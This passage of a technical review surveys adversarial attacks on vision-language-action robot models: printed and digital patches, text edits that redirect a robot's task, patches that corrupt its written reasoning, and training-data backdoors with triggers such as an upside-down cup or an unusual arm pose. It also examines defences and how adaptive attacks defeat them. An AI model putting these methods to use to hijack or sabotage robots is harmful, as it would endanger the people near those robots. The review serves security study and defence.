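Here $\Delta z$ is the patch's effect on the source model's features and $\Delta g$ is its effect on the target's. The smallest factor by which the map can scale a change is $\sigma_{\min}$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the error from the part the map doesn't explain. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the patch changes the source's features by 10 units, it must change the target's by at least 4. The bound is useless when $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero. Also, a large change in features may not make the robot move incorrectly.

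The method also draws the model's attention to the patch and makes the patch's features resemble words such as "pick up" and "left". Lu and colleagues made their patch using OpenVLA. On a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, the success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. On versions trained on one suite each, it fell from 97% to 43.5%, and on π0 it fell only from 92% to 86%.

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, so the striking result shows transfer between closely related models. The transfer tests also did not include random patches as a control. In Xu and colleagues' tests, random patches affected π0 by about as much as the six-point drop seen here, so that drop is weak evidence that optimising the pattern made a difference.

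### Mistaking the patch for an arm

Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built on this observation with a patch that exploits the model's reliance on locating the robot's arm in the camera image. The patch suppresses the real arm's features and imitates them, so the model plans from the wrong starting position.

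A control experiment supports this idea. On the version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO-Spatial, an ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate from 16% to 66%, while random noise raised it only to 27%. The suppression also matters, since removing it from the attack's objective eliminated most of the attack's effect on other models.

Fu and colleagues used OpenVLA and real-robot recordings to make a patch, then tested it in simulation on 12 models, four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. The average failure rate was 63.7% with the patch and 16.1% with random noise. Failure rates with the patch averaged 99.8% for OpenVLA, 73.5% for UniVLA and 17.8% for CronusVLA. Within UniVLA, the rate was 100% for the version trained on LIBERO-Object and 17.8% for the one trained on LIBERO-Goal. CronusVLA predicts continuous actions from several camera frames, but nobody has isolated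 the reason for its resistance. Its use of several frames is one possibility, although a patch left in the scene would appear in all of them.

### Starting from the ancestor

An attacker may not need access to any VLA model. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made patches using only the public vision-language model from which the target was built. For both OpenVLA and UniVLA, that model is Prismatic-7B. The patches disrupt Prismatic-7B's description of the scene and suppress the evidence for objects, attributes and relations named in the instruction.

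The experiment placed patches at random positions, with random noise and plain grey squares as controls. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.8% without a patch to 49.0% with noise and 33.2% with the optimised patch. UniVLA's rates were 93.1%, 67.6% and 46.0%. More than half of the drop came from the presence of any patch, but the optimised pattern lowered success by another 16 to 22 percentage points. Patches made from real-robot recordings gave almost the same results, so the attacker doesn't need pictures from the target's tasks.

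The attack depended on choosing the right ancestor. Patches made on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but has a different visual encoder, left success at 43.8%. Patches made on PaliGemma, which shares neither component in full, left it at 48.7%, about the same as with noise. Much of the inherited weakness seems to come from the visual encoder.

π0.5 was developed from PaliGemma, but that didn't help the attacker much. The robot's success rate was 96.6% without a patch, 94.6% with noise and 93.6% with the combined attack. Pang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training π0.5 changed many of PaliGemma's weights, and the denoising steps may smooth out disturbances. Tae and Lee's results count against the second explanation as a general rule, because an early error in π0 grew again during denoising. The change in weights looks more plausible, but Pang and colleagues didn't test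 the two explanations separately.

### How far transfer reaches

The table gives the transfer results as success rates averaged over LIBERO's four suites. The VLA-Hijack patches come from real-robot recordings, and the rest come from LIBERO.

| Attack | Source → target | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA | Base OpenVLA → fine-tuned OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 25.0% |
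| EDPA | Base π0 → fine-tuned π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA → OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 98.3% | Not reported | 5.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA → π0 | 92.0% | Not reported | 86.0% |
| VLA-Hijack | OpenVLA → UniVLA | 95.0% | 93.2% | 26.5% |
| VLA-Hijack | OpenVLA → CronusVLA | 91.8% | 90.5% | 82.2% |
| Ancestor attack | Prismatic-7B → OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| Ancestor attack | Prismatic-7B → UniVLA | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
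| Ancestor attack | PaliGemma → π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the experiments used different positions, numbers of trials and versions of the targets. But the large effects all occur between related models. Fu and colleagues present OpenVLA and UniVLA as different architectures, and the two models have different action heads, but both are built on Prismatic-7B. Some of VLA-Hijack's success on UniVLA may come from this shared base model.

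VLA-Hijack is an exception to this pattern. In the tests by Wang, Li and Xu described earlier, it cut π0's success on LIBERO-Object to 25%, a far larger effect than any other transfer method in the table had on a π model. This suggests that flow-matching models can also be made to misperceive the robot's arm. The small numbers in the table therefore don't prove that outsiders can't attack π0 or π0.5.

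### Working from the first few frames

Most of these attacks optimise a patch over a large collection of images. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests what an attacker can do after seeing only the start of a task. The attacker watches the first 10 to 40 frames, makes one patch and leaves it in place for the rest of the attempt, which can last 220 to 520 steps depending on the suite.

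The patch covers about 3.5% of the image and goes where the model's attention is highest. It diverts attention from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm towards a sharply curved path. On OpenVLA, attack success rose with the number of frames.

| Frames seen | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 73.8% |
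| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% |

At 20 frames a second, 30 frames cover 1.5 seconds of movement, and watching longer brought little benefit. The three older attacks did worse with the same footage, succeeding 46% to 62% of the time with 40 frames.

The main comparison did not include a random patch in the same spot, so some of the measured effect may come from covering something important where the model's attention is highest. The attacker needs only limited footage but must still have access to the model's weights. Earlier attacks on OpenVLA had already shown that a universal patch made from public recordings needs no footage of the target. The study is therefore most relevant to an attacker who knows the model and wants to tailor a patch to one workplace after a brief look at the robot.

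### Defences and adaptive attacks

Xu and colleagues tried to make OpenVLA's encoder more robust by training it to produce the same output for images with a patch added as the original encoder produced for the clean versions. They kept changing the patch during training so that the encoder wouldn't learn to ignore just one pattern. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Patch | Failure before | Failure after |
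|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| Largest action error | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Wrong direction | 97.4% | 61.4% |

The fine-tuning almost removed the effect of random noise and reduced performance only slightly when no patch was present. The model still failed most tasks against optimised patches, including 91% of LIBERO-Long tasks under EDPA. The defence helped against two attacks that weren't used in training. But Xu and colleagues don't report testing it against an adaptive attack, in which an attacker makes a new patch using the fine-tuned encoder's weights. Such an attack could shrink the improvement considerably.

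Tae and Lee tested JPEG compression of the camera image, which can blur the fine pattern of a patch. At one quality setting, compression reduced the DRIFT attack's success rate to 2%, but the rate recovered to 28.7% when they included compression in the attack's optimisation. Compression still helped a great deal, but testing only the original patch would have made it look almost perfect. It was also less useful on long tasks, where the original attack still succeeded 16% to 21% of the time under even the heaviest compression.

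The visual-proprioceptive consistency check that Wang, Li and Xu published in November 2026 suits attacks such as VLA-Hijack that imitate or hide an arm. An adaptive attack on this check would use a patch that changes the command while keeping the arm's apparent position consistent with the sensors. Such a patch may be possible, because DRIFT's objective does not include the arm's position and the attack typically makes the gripper close too early. Testing only against existing patches would therefore leave an important gap in the evidence for this defence. CertVLA avoids the problem for one patch of limited size, since its guarantee covers every possible pattern.

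### From pasted pixels to a printed patch

In most of these experiments, software replaces a block of pixels in each picture, so the patch never catches a reflection or goes out of focus, and the arm never passes in front of it. Some teams rotate and skew the patch during optimisation to prepare it for real viewing angles, and Pang and colleagues also vary its brightness and contrast. For a robot with two cameras, Xu and colleagues gave each camera a separate patch because they couldn't work out how one object would look from both views. A real sticker on a table would have to work from both views with the same pattern, or the attacker would need two stickers and some control over which camera sees which.

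DRIFT avoids part of this problem because a sticker on the gripper stays in nearly the same place in the wrist camera's image, but the attacker has to touch the robot to attach it. DRIFT was tested only in simulation, so the effect of a printed sticker is unknown.

Lu and colleagues suggest that trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy can compensate for some wrong commands on a real arm, which may weaken the attack. When they tested their printed patch on a real arm, in three tasks with three attempts each, the robot failed every attempt. This shows that a printed patch can sometimes transfer to a real robot, but nine attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate for the attack.

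Simulation is good at finding failures but much worse at showing that a model is safe. When DRIFT causes 99% of normally successful tasks to fail and a random patch causes 4% to fail, the model is clearly responding to the pattern, and lighting can't explain the difference. A tester can also run thousands of attempts from identical starting positions, which would be slow and risky on a real arm. But π0 looked robust until someone attacked its denoising steps, and its failure rate jumped when the pixel limit rose from 5% to 10%. A low failure rate applies only to the attacks and limits tested, and a different attack may succeed more often.

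A failed LIBERO task doesn't show how dangerous the failure was. The program records the same result whether the arm freezes, drops a bowl or swings towards where a person would be standing. Estimating harm requires measuring speed, force and contact on a robot with the same controller and safety limits as the one that will be deployed. Experiments with flat patches also provide little evidence about attacks that use specially shaped objects or interfere directly with the camera sensor, which don't have to look like a coloured square.

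## Experiments that alter instructions and reasoning text

A chat model can refuse a harmful request with words such as "I can't help with that" because its training included examples of such refusals. A robot built on the same language model may lose this behaviour. OpenVLA responds to every instruction with seven action values, each chosen from 256 bins, and no bin means "no". The closest equivalent is to stay still, but imitation training rewards stillness only where the human operator kept the robot still, and the operators were recording tasks they had agreed to do. The underlying model may still encode that a request is harmful, but nothing in this training connects that information to stopping.

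*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLA models with impossible instructions instead of harmful ones. The instructions contradicted themselves, named missing objects, misdescribed the layout or asked for something physically impossible. The models still completed the original task in between 22.5% (OpenVLA) and 77.2% (π0.5) of attempts.

The failures weren't refusals either. Hou and her co-authors examined failed attempts where the same model had succeeded from the same starting position with a valid instruction. On average, the robot's hand still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach towards the original object, and its movements shrank by only 13% to 37%. Telling the models to check the request first didn't reliably help. With π0-FAST, a token-based version of π0, that prompt cut completion under impossible instructions by 20.8 percentage points but cut success on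 valid tasks by 38.8 points.

Developers can restore something like refusal through training. In *Do What?* (2025), Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues trained a VLA model to detect false premises and reply with a clarification or correction before acting.

### Reaching any command

In 2025, Jones, Robey and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, adapted a method for jailbreaking chatbots to robots. With access to OpenVLA's weights, they optimised extra text that made the model output a movement command of their choice. Li and colleagues describe the result as full reachability of the action space of commonly used VLA models. For a given image $o$, this means

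$$\forall a \in \mathcal{A}\;\; \exists x:\;\; \pi_\theta(o, x) = a$$

or, in words, that for every command $a$ the robot can execute, some text $x$ makes the model produce it. OpenVLA has $256^7$ possible commands, about 72 quadrillion, so an experiment can only sample them.

The attacker supplies the text once, at the start of a task. The effect often lasted for many steps, even though the camera image kept changing.

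A chatbot jailbreak has to overcome safety training to produce output with a forbidden meaning. No single robot movement is forbidden in this way. Moving the hand a centimetre to the left is harmless unless a glass or someone's fingers are in the way. An attack that triggers a chosen movement therefore has no learned refusal to overcome, and its text need not mention harm, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests could miss it. But an arm that keeps repeating one chosen command will rarely finish a task, so being able to trigger any command is a much weaker result than making the robot do a particular job.

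### Redirecting a whole task

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested that stronger kind of control. Suppose the instruction is to put the bowl on the stove, and the attacker wants it on the plate. The robot has to reach, grasp, lift, carry, align and release the bowl while the attacker's text stays the same. Each movement also changes the next image, so a text that works on recorded images may fail on the new images that the robot's movements produce.

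For a task with $K$ replanning steps, they bound the distance $D$ between the robot's final state and the end of a run that completes the attacker's task:

$$D \le c\,\big(\alpha^{K-1}\epsilon_0 + \alpha^{K-2}\epsilon_1 + \dots + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \epsilon_{K-1}\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the error in the commands at replanning step $k$, compared with commands that would achieve the attacker's goal from the robot's actual state at that step. The constant $c$ limits how strongly commands affect the state, and $\alpha$ limits how fast differences grow. If $\alpha$ is 1.1 and the task has 20 replanning steps, an error at the first step counts about six times as much as the same error at the last step. An attacker therefore has to get the early movements right, and testing one action in isolation can't show whether an attack does this.

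The altered text had to stay close to the original, still read as the original command, and contain neither the attacker's goal nor any wording that cancelled the instruction. Without these limits, an attacker who controls the instruction could simply tell the robot to do a different task. A nearly identical text might also get past a person checking the log. An attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task and failed the original one.

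Across nine VLA models in LIBERO, attack success rates ranged from 82.8% for VLA-0, which outputs its actions as ordinary text, to 97.5% for π0.5. The attacks changed an average of 3.4 characters. These rates cover only attempts in which the model could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked directly. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task in 69.4% of cases, so its 91.8% attack success rate amounts to at most 64% of all attempts. For π0.5, the maximum is 89%.

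The attacker also needs a lot of access, because the search ran candidate texts repeatedly in the same scene from the same starting position and queried the model along the way. It produced a text for that one situation, so the results don't show that a single misspelling would redirect a robot whose surroundings vary. On a real SO-100 arm, the altered instructions also sharply reduced success on the original tasks.

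In π0.5, the altered destination word caused most of the effect. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activations for that word with those from the correct spelling, the first movements no longer headed for the attacker's target. Replacing the activations for words such as "put" or "bowl" made little difference.

Correcting the spelling before the text reached π0.5 cut attack success on LIBERO-Goal from 95.1% to 31.8%. Mapping each instruction to the nearest entry on a list of approved tasks cut attack success to 7.4% and kept 94.2% of clean success. The second defence loses much of the flexibility of natural-language instructions, though a warehouse robot with a dozen jobs may not need it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues don't report an adaptive attack against either filter, and an attacker who knew about the spelling correction could look for changes that produce real words.

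### Text, images and both together

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a set of attacks called VLA-Fool and ran it on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO. Text optimised with the model's weights caused an average failure rate of 79%. Adding random code to the instruction, which requires no access to the weights, caused 82%. Image patches resembling small objects caused about 75% failure, and patches on the robot's arm caused 100%. Changing the image and text together caused 96–100% failure.

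The arm patch alone made every attempt fail, so the combined attack could not score worse, and these figures don't show whether the two kinds of change reinforce each other. The combined tests also appear to pair material from different LIBERO suites. If the requested object was missing from the scene, the robot could not have succeeded.

Yan and colleagues' main results include no baseline without an attack, and each task had only five attempts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time without an attack. Yan and colleagues also stopped each attempt after 200 steps, while other teams allow up to 520 for the longest tasks, so some long tasks may have run out of time.

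Some of the text changes also altered what the robot should do. Yan and colleagues substituted colours and added negations, then checked whether the robot completed the original task, so a robot that correctly followed the new wording would fail the test.

The results of *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark with 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes, are similarly hard to interpret. Its image attacks digitally overlay misleading words, such as "bottle" on a cup or "open" on a drawer that should be closed, much like the printed signs that researchers have used to command robots. Its instruction attacks ask for something impossible, such as a "red blue cup" or a drawer that moves upwards. *VLA-RISK* reports average attack success of 64% for instructions and 39% for images, and concludes that instruction attacks do more damage.

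Attack success for images is the relative fall in completed tasks, whereas for instructions it is the share of normal success that remains, on the view that a robot should not carry out an impossible order. A model that ignored every instruction would therefore show 100% attack success. The benchmark also kept the wordings that scored highest on this measure, which favours instructions the model was likely to ignore.

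Retained success measures the effects of both kinds of change on the same scale. The three columns cover misleading words about objects, actions and spatial relations.

| Model and task | What changed | Object | Action | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, handling objects | Words in the image | 43% | 37% | 48% |
| OpenVLA, handling objects | Instruction | 76% | 81% | 87% |
| OpenVLA, choosing a painting | Words in the image | 80% | 80% | 84% |
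| OpenVLA, choosing a painting | Instruction | 52% | 56% | 32% |
| π0, choosing a painting | Words in the image | 73% | 62% | 59% |
| π0, choosing a painting | Instruction | 81% | 76% | 43% |

The image changes disrupted OpenVLA far more than the instruction changes when it handled objects, but the reverse was true when it had to choose a painting from a description. This makes sense if the model uses words mainly when the scene alone doesn't make the task clear, although each painting result comes from only 64 episodes.

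In the driving tests, words in the image increased the average error in the predicted path by 0.18 to 0.60 metres, and altered instructions increased the same measure by 0.06 to 0.20 metres. These were open-loop tests on recorded frames, so a wrong prediction never affected the car's motion.

The image results fit the prediction that printed text can influence a robot, but the comparison has no matched control with meaningless letters. The software placed object labels at the centre of the target object, so some of the drop in performance may have come from covering the object. *VLA-RISK* has no condition that changes the image and the instruction together.

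### When the model writes down its reasoning

Some VLA models produce an intermediate plan before each chunk of movement, such as a sentence, a box around the target object or a sketched path. The plan becomes an input to the next stage of the model, so changing it may change the movement. Developers present readable plans as a safety feature, because a person can inspect and correct them.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how much DeepThinkVLA relies on the reasoning text it writes. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 attempts on LIBERO-Goal for each combination.

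| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Altered | 76.5% |
| Altered | Written from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| Altered | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they share the same wrong instruction and differ only in the reasoning. Supplying the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks, so the movements depend on what the reasoning text contains. They also depend on the instruction, since success was still 38 points below the clean rate. Before running the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

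Altered reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points on the other three LIBERO suites, where more of the task can be inferred from the scene. Testing on those suites alone would have suggested that the model's reasoning has little effect on its actions.

An attacker who rewrites the reasoning directly must control software that runs between the model's two stages, and someone with that much access may also be able to change the motor commands. An attack through the camera is more worrying. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a patch that changes the reasoning so that the robot carries out a different task chosen by the attacker. The patch could be printed as a tablecloth, but they needed the model's weights to design it.

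The first experiment tested which input a model follows when the instruction and the reasoning disagree. GraspVLA, which reasons by marking an object and a grasp position, completed the task given in the reasoning in 94.2% of attempts and the task given in the instruction in none. Neither input clearly dominated in MolmoAct, which sketches a path, or in InstructVLA, which writes subtasks.

In simulation, the patch made the robots complete the attacker's task in 52.5% of attempts on average, compared with 1.6% for random noise and 5.5% for a patch aimed only at the movements. The rates were 75.8% for GraspVLA, 48.1% for MolmoAct and 33.7% for InstructVLA. A patch aimed only at the reasoning succeeded in 4% of attempts on InstructVLA, which often wrote the attacker's subtask but then made useless, repetitive movements. Corrupted reasoning can therefore control one model's actions but only disrupt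 another's.

The attack weakened when the target differed from the model used to make the patch. Its success rate fell from 48% to 18% when a patch made on one version of MolmoAct was used on another, and from 33% to 9% between two versions of InstructVLA. In a physical test with a printed patch, a robot arm running GraspVLA picked up a knife instead of a carrot in 5 of 15 trials. When objects partly covered the patch, one version of the patch succeeded in 17 of 50 trials and another in 19 of 50.

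Huang and colleagues also built a check that compares the reasoning with the user's instruction before the robot moves. It rejected 87% to 93% of attacks, but it also rejected 13% to 23% of normal runs, which would often interrupt work in a warehouse. The check can't catch an altered instruction, because the reasoning will match it. A patch that changed the movements but not the reasoning would also get through, although such patches rarely worked in this study.

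### Following the scene and ignoring the words

Some models barely react to changes in wording because they make little use of the instruction. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, tested for this with ICBench, which keeps the scene the same but changes the instruction to contradict it. For example, a robot facing a black bowl might be told to pick up the white bowl. Three models attempted 30 LIBERO tasks, 50 times for each version of the instruction. Under contradictory instructions, they still completed the original task in 76.4% to 99.8% of attempts. The table gives the results for LIBERO-Goal, where the words should matter most.

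| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Object wrongly described | 90.2% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Destination wrongly described | 84.4% | 90.4% | 98.2% |
| Both wrongly described | 88.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| Impossible spatial relation | 76.4% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

Completing the original task after the instruction has changed isn't always a mistake. A person asked for the white bowl might reasonably hand over the only bowl on the table, even if it isn't white. Putting a bottle on top of a cabinet after being told to put it underneath is harder to defend, and π0.5 completed the original task in 93.6% of attempts with instructions of that kind.

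The training data offer an explanation. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) separates the influence of the scene from that of the instruction using Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a, o)$$

The first factor is how likely an action $a$ is given the image $o$ alone, and the second is how well the instruction $l$ fits that action. If every training picture of a certain table comes with the same task, the first factor already identifies the right action, and the model can reduce its training loss without learning the second. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions completed 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that had them.

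A model that ignores its instructions can look robust. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that received a string of random letters and still put the salad dressing in the basket, following almost the same path as usual. That model would get a perfect score on a test of typing errors. Results from the distractor instructions in LIBERO-MOR can be misread in the same way. To check whether a model understands its instructions, a tester needs to pair a paraphrase, which should leave the movement the same, with a request for a different object in the same scene, which should change it. A model that ignores language will pass only the paraphrase test.

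A model can pass both tests by relying on a simple visual habit that happens to match the words. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that models could learn to link "red" with moving down because the red object had always been at the bottom. Swapping the objects' positions exposes this shortcut.

Zhang and her co-authors also tried shifting the model's attention towards the instruction while it ran, without retraining. When LIBERO-Goal instructions contained impossible spatial relations, π0 still completed the task 36.4% of the time, down from 76.4%. π0.5 got slightly worse, with completion rising from 93.6% to 96.2%. Success with normal instructions fell by at most four points on any suite. On a real arm, π0 hovered or closed its gripper on nothing when the instruction was contradictory. That is better than doing the wrong task, but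 given Hou and colleagues' results, an empty grasp may be a failed attempt rather than a decision to stop.

A model that neglects its instructions can still be attacked through them. π0.5 completed nearly all its tasks when ICBench gave it contradictory instructions, yet a change of two or three characters redirected it in 97.5% of the attempts where both tasks were possible. ICBench used fixed edits that described nothing the robot could do, so a familiar task was the easiest response. The redirection attack searched for the worst edit in scenes where π0.5 already had a second task it could perform. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted little to rephrasing or to the names of missing objects, but strongly to empty instructions and direction words.

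## Experiments that tamper with training data and stored weights

An attacker can also tamper with the model instead of the robot's inputs. A company that deploys a VLA robot often downloads a public checkpoint, pays an outside firm to fine-tune it on demonstrations that other people recorded, and loads a compressed copy of the weights onto the robot's computer. Each step gives someone different a chance to interfere. The checkpoint's publisher controls all of the original training but doesn't know which tasks the company will add. A contractor who records demonstrations may control a few per cent of the data and never see the model. A malicious program on the robot's computer has no part in training, but it may be able to alter the weights in memory.

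A digital signature on the weight file proves who published it and that nobody has changed it since. Checking the signature will therefore detect a swapped copy, but not a hidden behaviour that the publisher trained into the model. A check at start-up also won't detect later changes to the weights in memory.

### Why a backdoored model passes clean tests

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, write the training objective for a poisoned dataset as the sum of two losses:

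$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^{\dagger} \mid x^{\dagger})\big]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary image and instruction, $a$ is the demonstrated action, $x^\dagger$ is an input that contains the trigger, and $a^\dagger$ is the action the attacker wants. A model with billions of weights can usually reduce both losses at once, because it can use the trigger to select which behaviour to produce. Clean success depends only on the first loss, so a backdoored model can match one without a backdoor on every ordinary task.

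More clean trials barely help. If the trigger appears by chance in one trial in a thousand, 200 trials have an 18% chance of including it. Even then, the tester would see one failure on top of the roughly ten that a model with 95% clean success would produce anyway.

### Triggers in the camera image

In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker is the outside firm that runs the training. The firm first alters the visual part of the model so that a picture with the trigger produces very different features from the same picture without it. It then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations. The part that produces actions is never trained on the altered features, so the robot moves incoherently when the trigger appears. The cosine similarity between the features of clean and triggered pictures fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

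The tests used four versions of OpenVLA on LIBERO and three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the backdoored models completed 93.3% to 100% of tasks, close to the 95% to 98.3% that unaltered models completed. With a trigger, they completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations of suite and trigger, and 5% in the other two. Unaltered models completed at least 93.3% with the same triggers in view, so the mug and stick didn't cause the failures just by being in the way.

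*BadVLA* combines these numbers into a single score, capped at 100%:

$$\text{attack success} = \left(1 - \frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{S^{0}_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{S^{0}_{\text{clean}}}$$

$S$ is the backdoored model's success rate and $S^0$ is the unaltered model's. The second factor lowers an attack's score if it also reduces performance without the trigger. For the stick on LIBERO-Long, success with the trigger fell from 96.7% to 5% and clean success fell from 96.7% to 93.3%, which gives a score of 91.5%.

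In the same tests, a simpler attack that paired a trigger with random movements in the training data cut the model's success rate to zero even when the trigger was absent. Later experiments show that poisoned training data doesn't always cause such obvious damage, so a contractor who can only supply data can be more than a minor threat.

### The arm's starting pose as a trigger

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, assumed an attacker who could alter 10% of the fine-tuning demonstrations but had no access to the model. The trigger is a slightly unusual starting pose of the arm. Someone has to put the arm in that pose, which the researchers suggest a maintenance technician could do when resetting the joints during calibration.

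In experiments with SmolVLA, the results depended heavily on the attacker's choice of movement. Random movements in the poisoned demonstrations gave an attack success of 68% to 76% and reduced clean success to between 69% and 79%. A consistent kind of wrong movement raised both to roughly 90%. Simple data poisoning therefore probably failed in *BadVLA* because the movements were random, and poisoning through data alone remains a threat.

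Most of the evidence comes from a real SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm, on five tasks such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. Across SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA, attacks triggered by the arm's starting pose succeeded 89.5% to 96.1% of the time. Without the trigger, task success stayed within about four percentage points of the unpoisoned models. On the same arm, BadVLA's visible triggers reached only 54% to 76%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to changes in lighting and viewpoint. On LIBERO, where the camera image hardly varies, the starting pose had almost no advantage, with 82% to 90% success on the same three models compared with 81% to 89% for BadVLA.

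Two things weaken these results. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful when the robot fails its task after the trigger appears. They give no failure rate for an unpoisoned model starting from the same odd pose, so some of those attempts might have failed without the poisoning. Standard OpenVLA also receives no joint readings, so the poisoned OpenVLA model must have recognised the pose from the image or received an extra input.

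Defences that clean up the camera image do little against this attack. When JPEG compression had reduced image quality to half, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, while clean success had dropped sharply. A simpler precaution would be for the robot's own controller to move the arm to a fixed pose before each task. This would remove the technician's opportunity to attack, unless the technician could also change the fixed pose or the calibration it depends on.

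### An upside-down cup and a flow-matching model

BadVLA's original experiments covered models that output tokens. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacked the flow-matching model π0. The attacker poisons 5 of the 50 demonstrations for each task, fine-tunes a public checkpoint on the full set, and publishes the result as an improved version.

FlowHijack's poisoned training changes the direction that the model predicts early in denoising. One version of the attack locks the arm in a fixed pose. The other adds a small constant offset to the action, so the gripper narrowly misses its target. Tae and Lee's patches on π0 also did their damage in the early steps, which suggests that this stage is sensitive to very different attacks.

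The triggers are ordinary features of a workplace, such as an upside-down cup or a plant in the background. With the cup and the small offset, the backdoored π0 failed 100% of triggered attempts on LIBERO-Goal, 91.1% on Spatial, 73.1% on Object and 64.4% on Long. When An and colleagues adapted BadVLA to π0 and used the same cup, the failure rates were 11.2%, 13.4%, 68.9% and 62.2%, respectively. They argue that BadVLA does poorly with the cup because a good visual model barely distinguishes upright cups from upside-down ones. This doesn't explain why the two methods had similar rates on Object and Long. With a conspicuous white square as the trigger, the adapted BadVLA had a failure rate of at least 95% on every suite.

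The robot failed in only about 10% of attempts when the cup stood upright or lay on its side, so a tester would have to place a cup upside down to expose the backdoor. A filter that rejected runs ending more than 10 centimetres from the target cut the locked-pose attack's success rate from 100% to 17.8%, but the offset attack's only to 82.2%. Training also kept the speed of the malicious movements close to normal, so a speed limit would be unlikely to stop them. An and colleagues repeated the attack on a real Franka arm but describe individual cases without giving success rates.

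| Backdoor and test | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Poisoned share | Clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA: OpenVLA, simulated | The whole training process | Pixel block, mug or stick | Not given | 93.3–100% | 91.5–100% |
| State Backdoor: SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA, real arm | Some fine-tuning data, and the arm before a task | Starting pose | 10% | 86.6–97.1% | 89.5–96.1% |
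| FlowHijack (offset version): π0, simulated | Fine-tuning of a checkpoint that others download | Upside-down cup | 10% | 82.8–98.8% | 64.4–100% |

The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the methods because BadVLA's adjusts for an unaltered model's performance, while the other two count every failed attempt with the trigger present.

### Backdoors compared on the same models

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on several attacks against OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST. Each backdoor attack poisoned 4% of the demonstrations. The attacks included TabVLA, which makes the gripper open, and the team's own BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot perform a whole sequence of movements that the attacker chose. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO suites.

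| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, red mug | The task fails | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| TabVLA, red dot in the image | The robot stays in the attacker's fixed state | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% |
| TabVLA, extra word in the instruction | The same | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| BackdoorVLA, object and word | The robot performs the attacker's sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |
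| Chosen-action patch, no backdoor | The task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |

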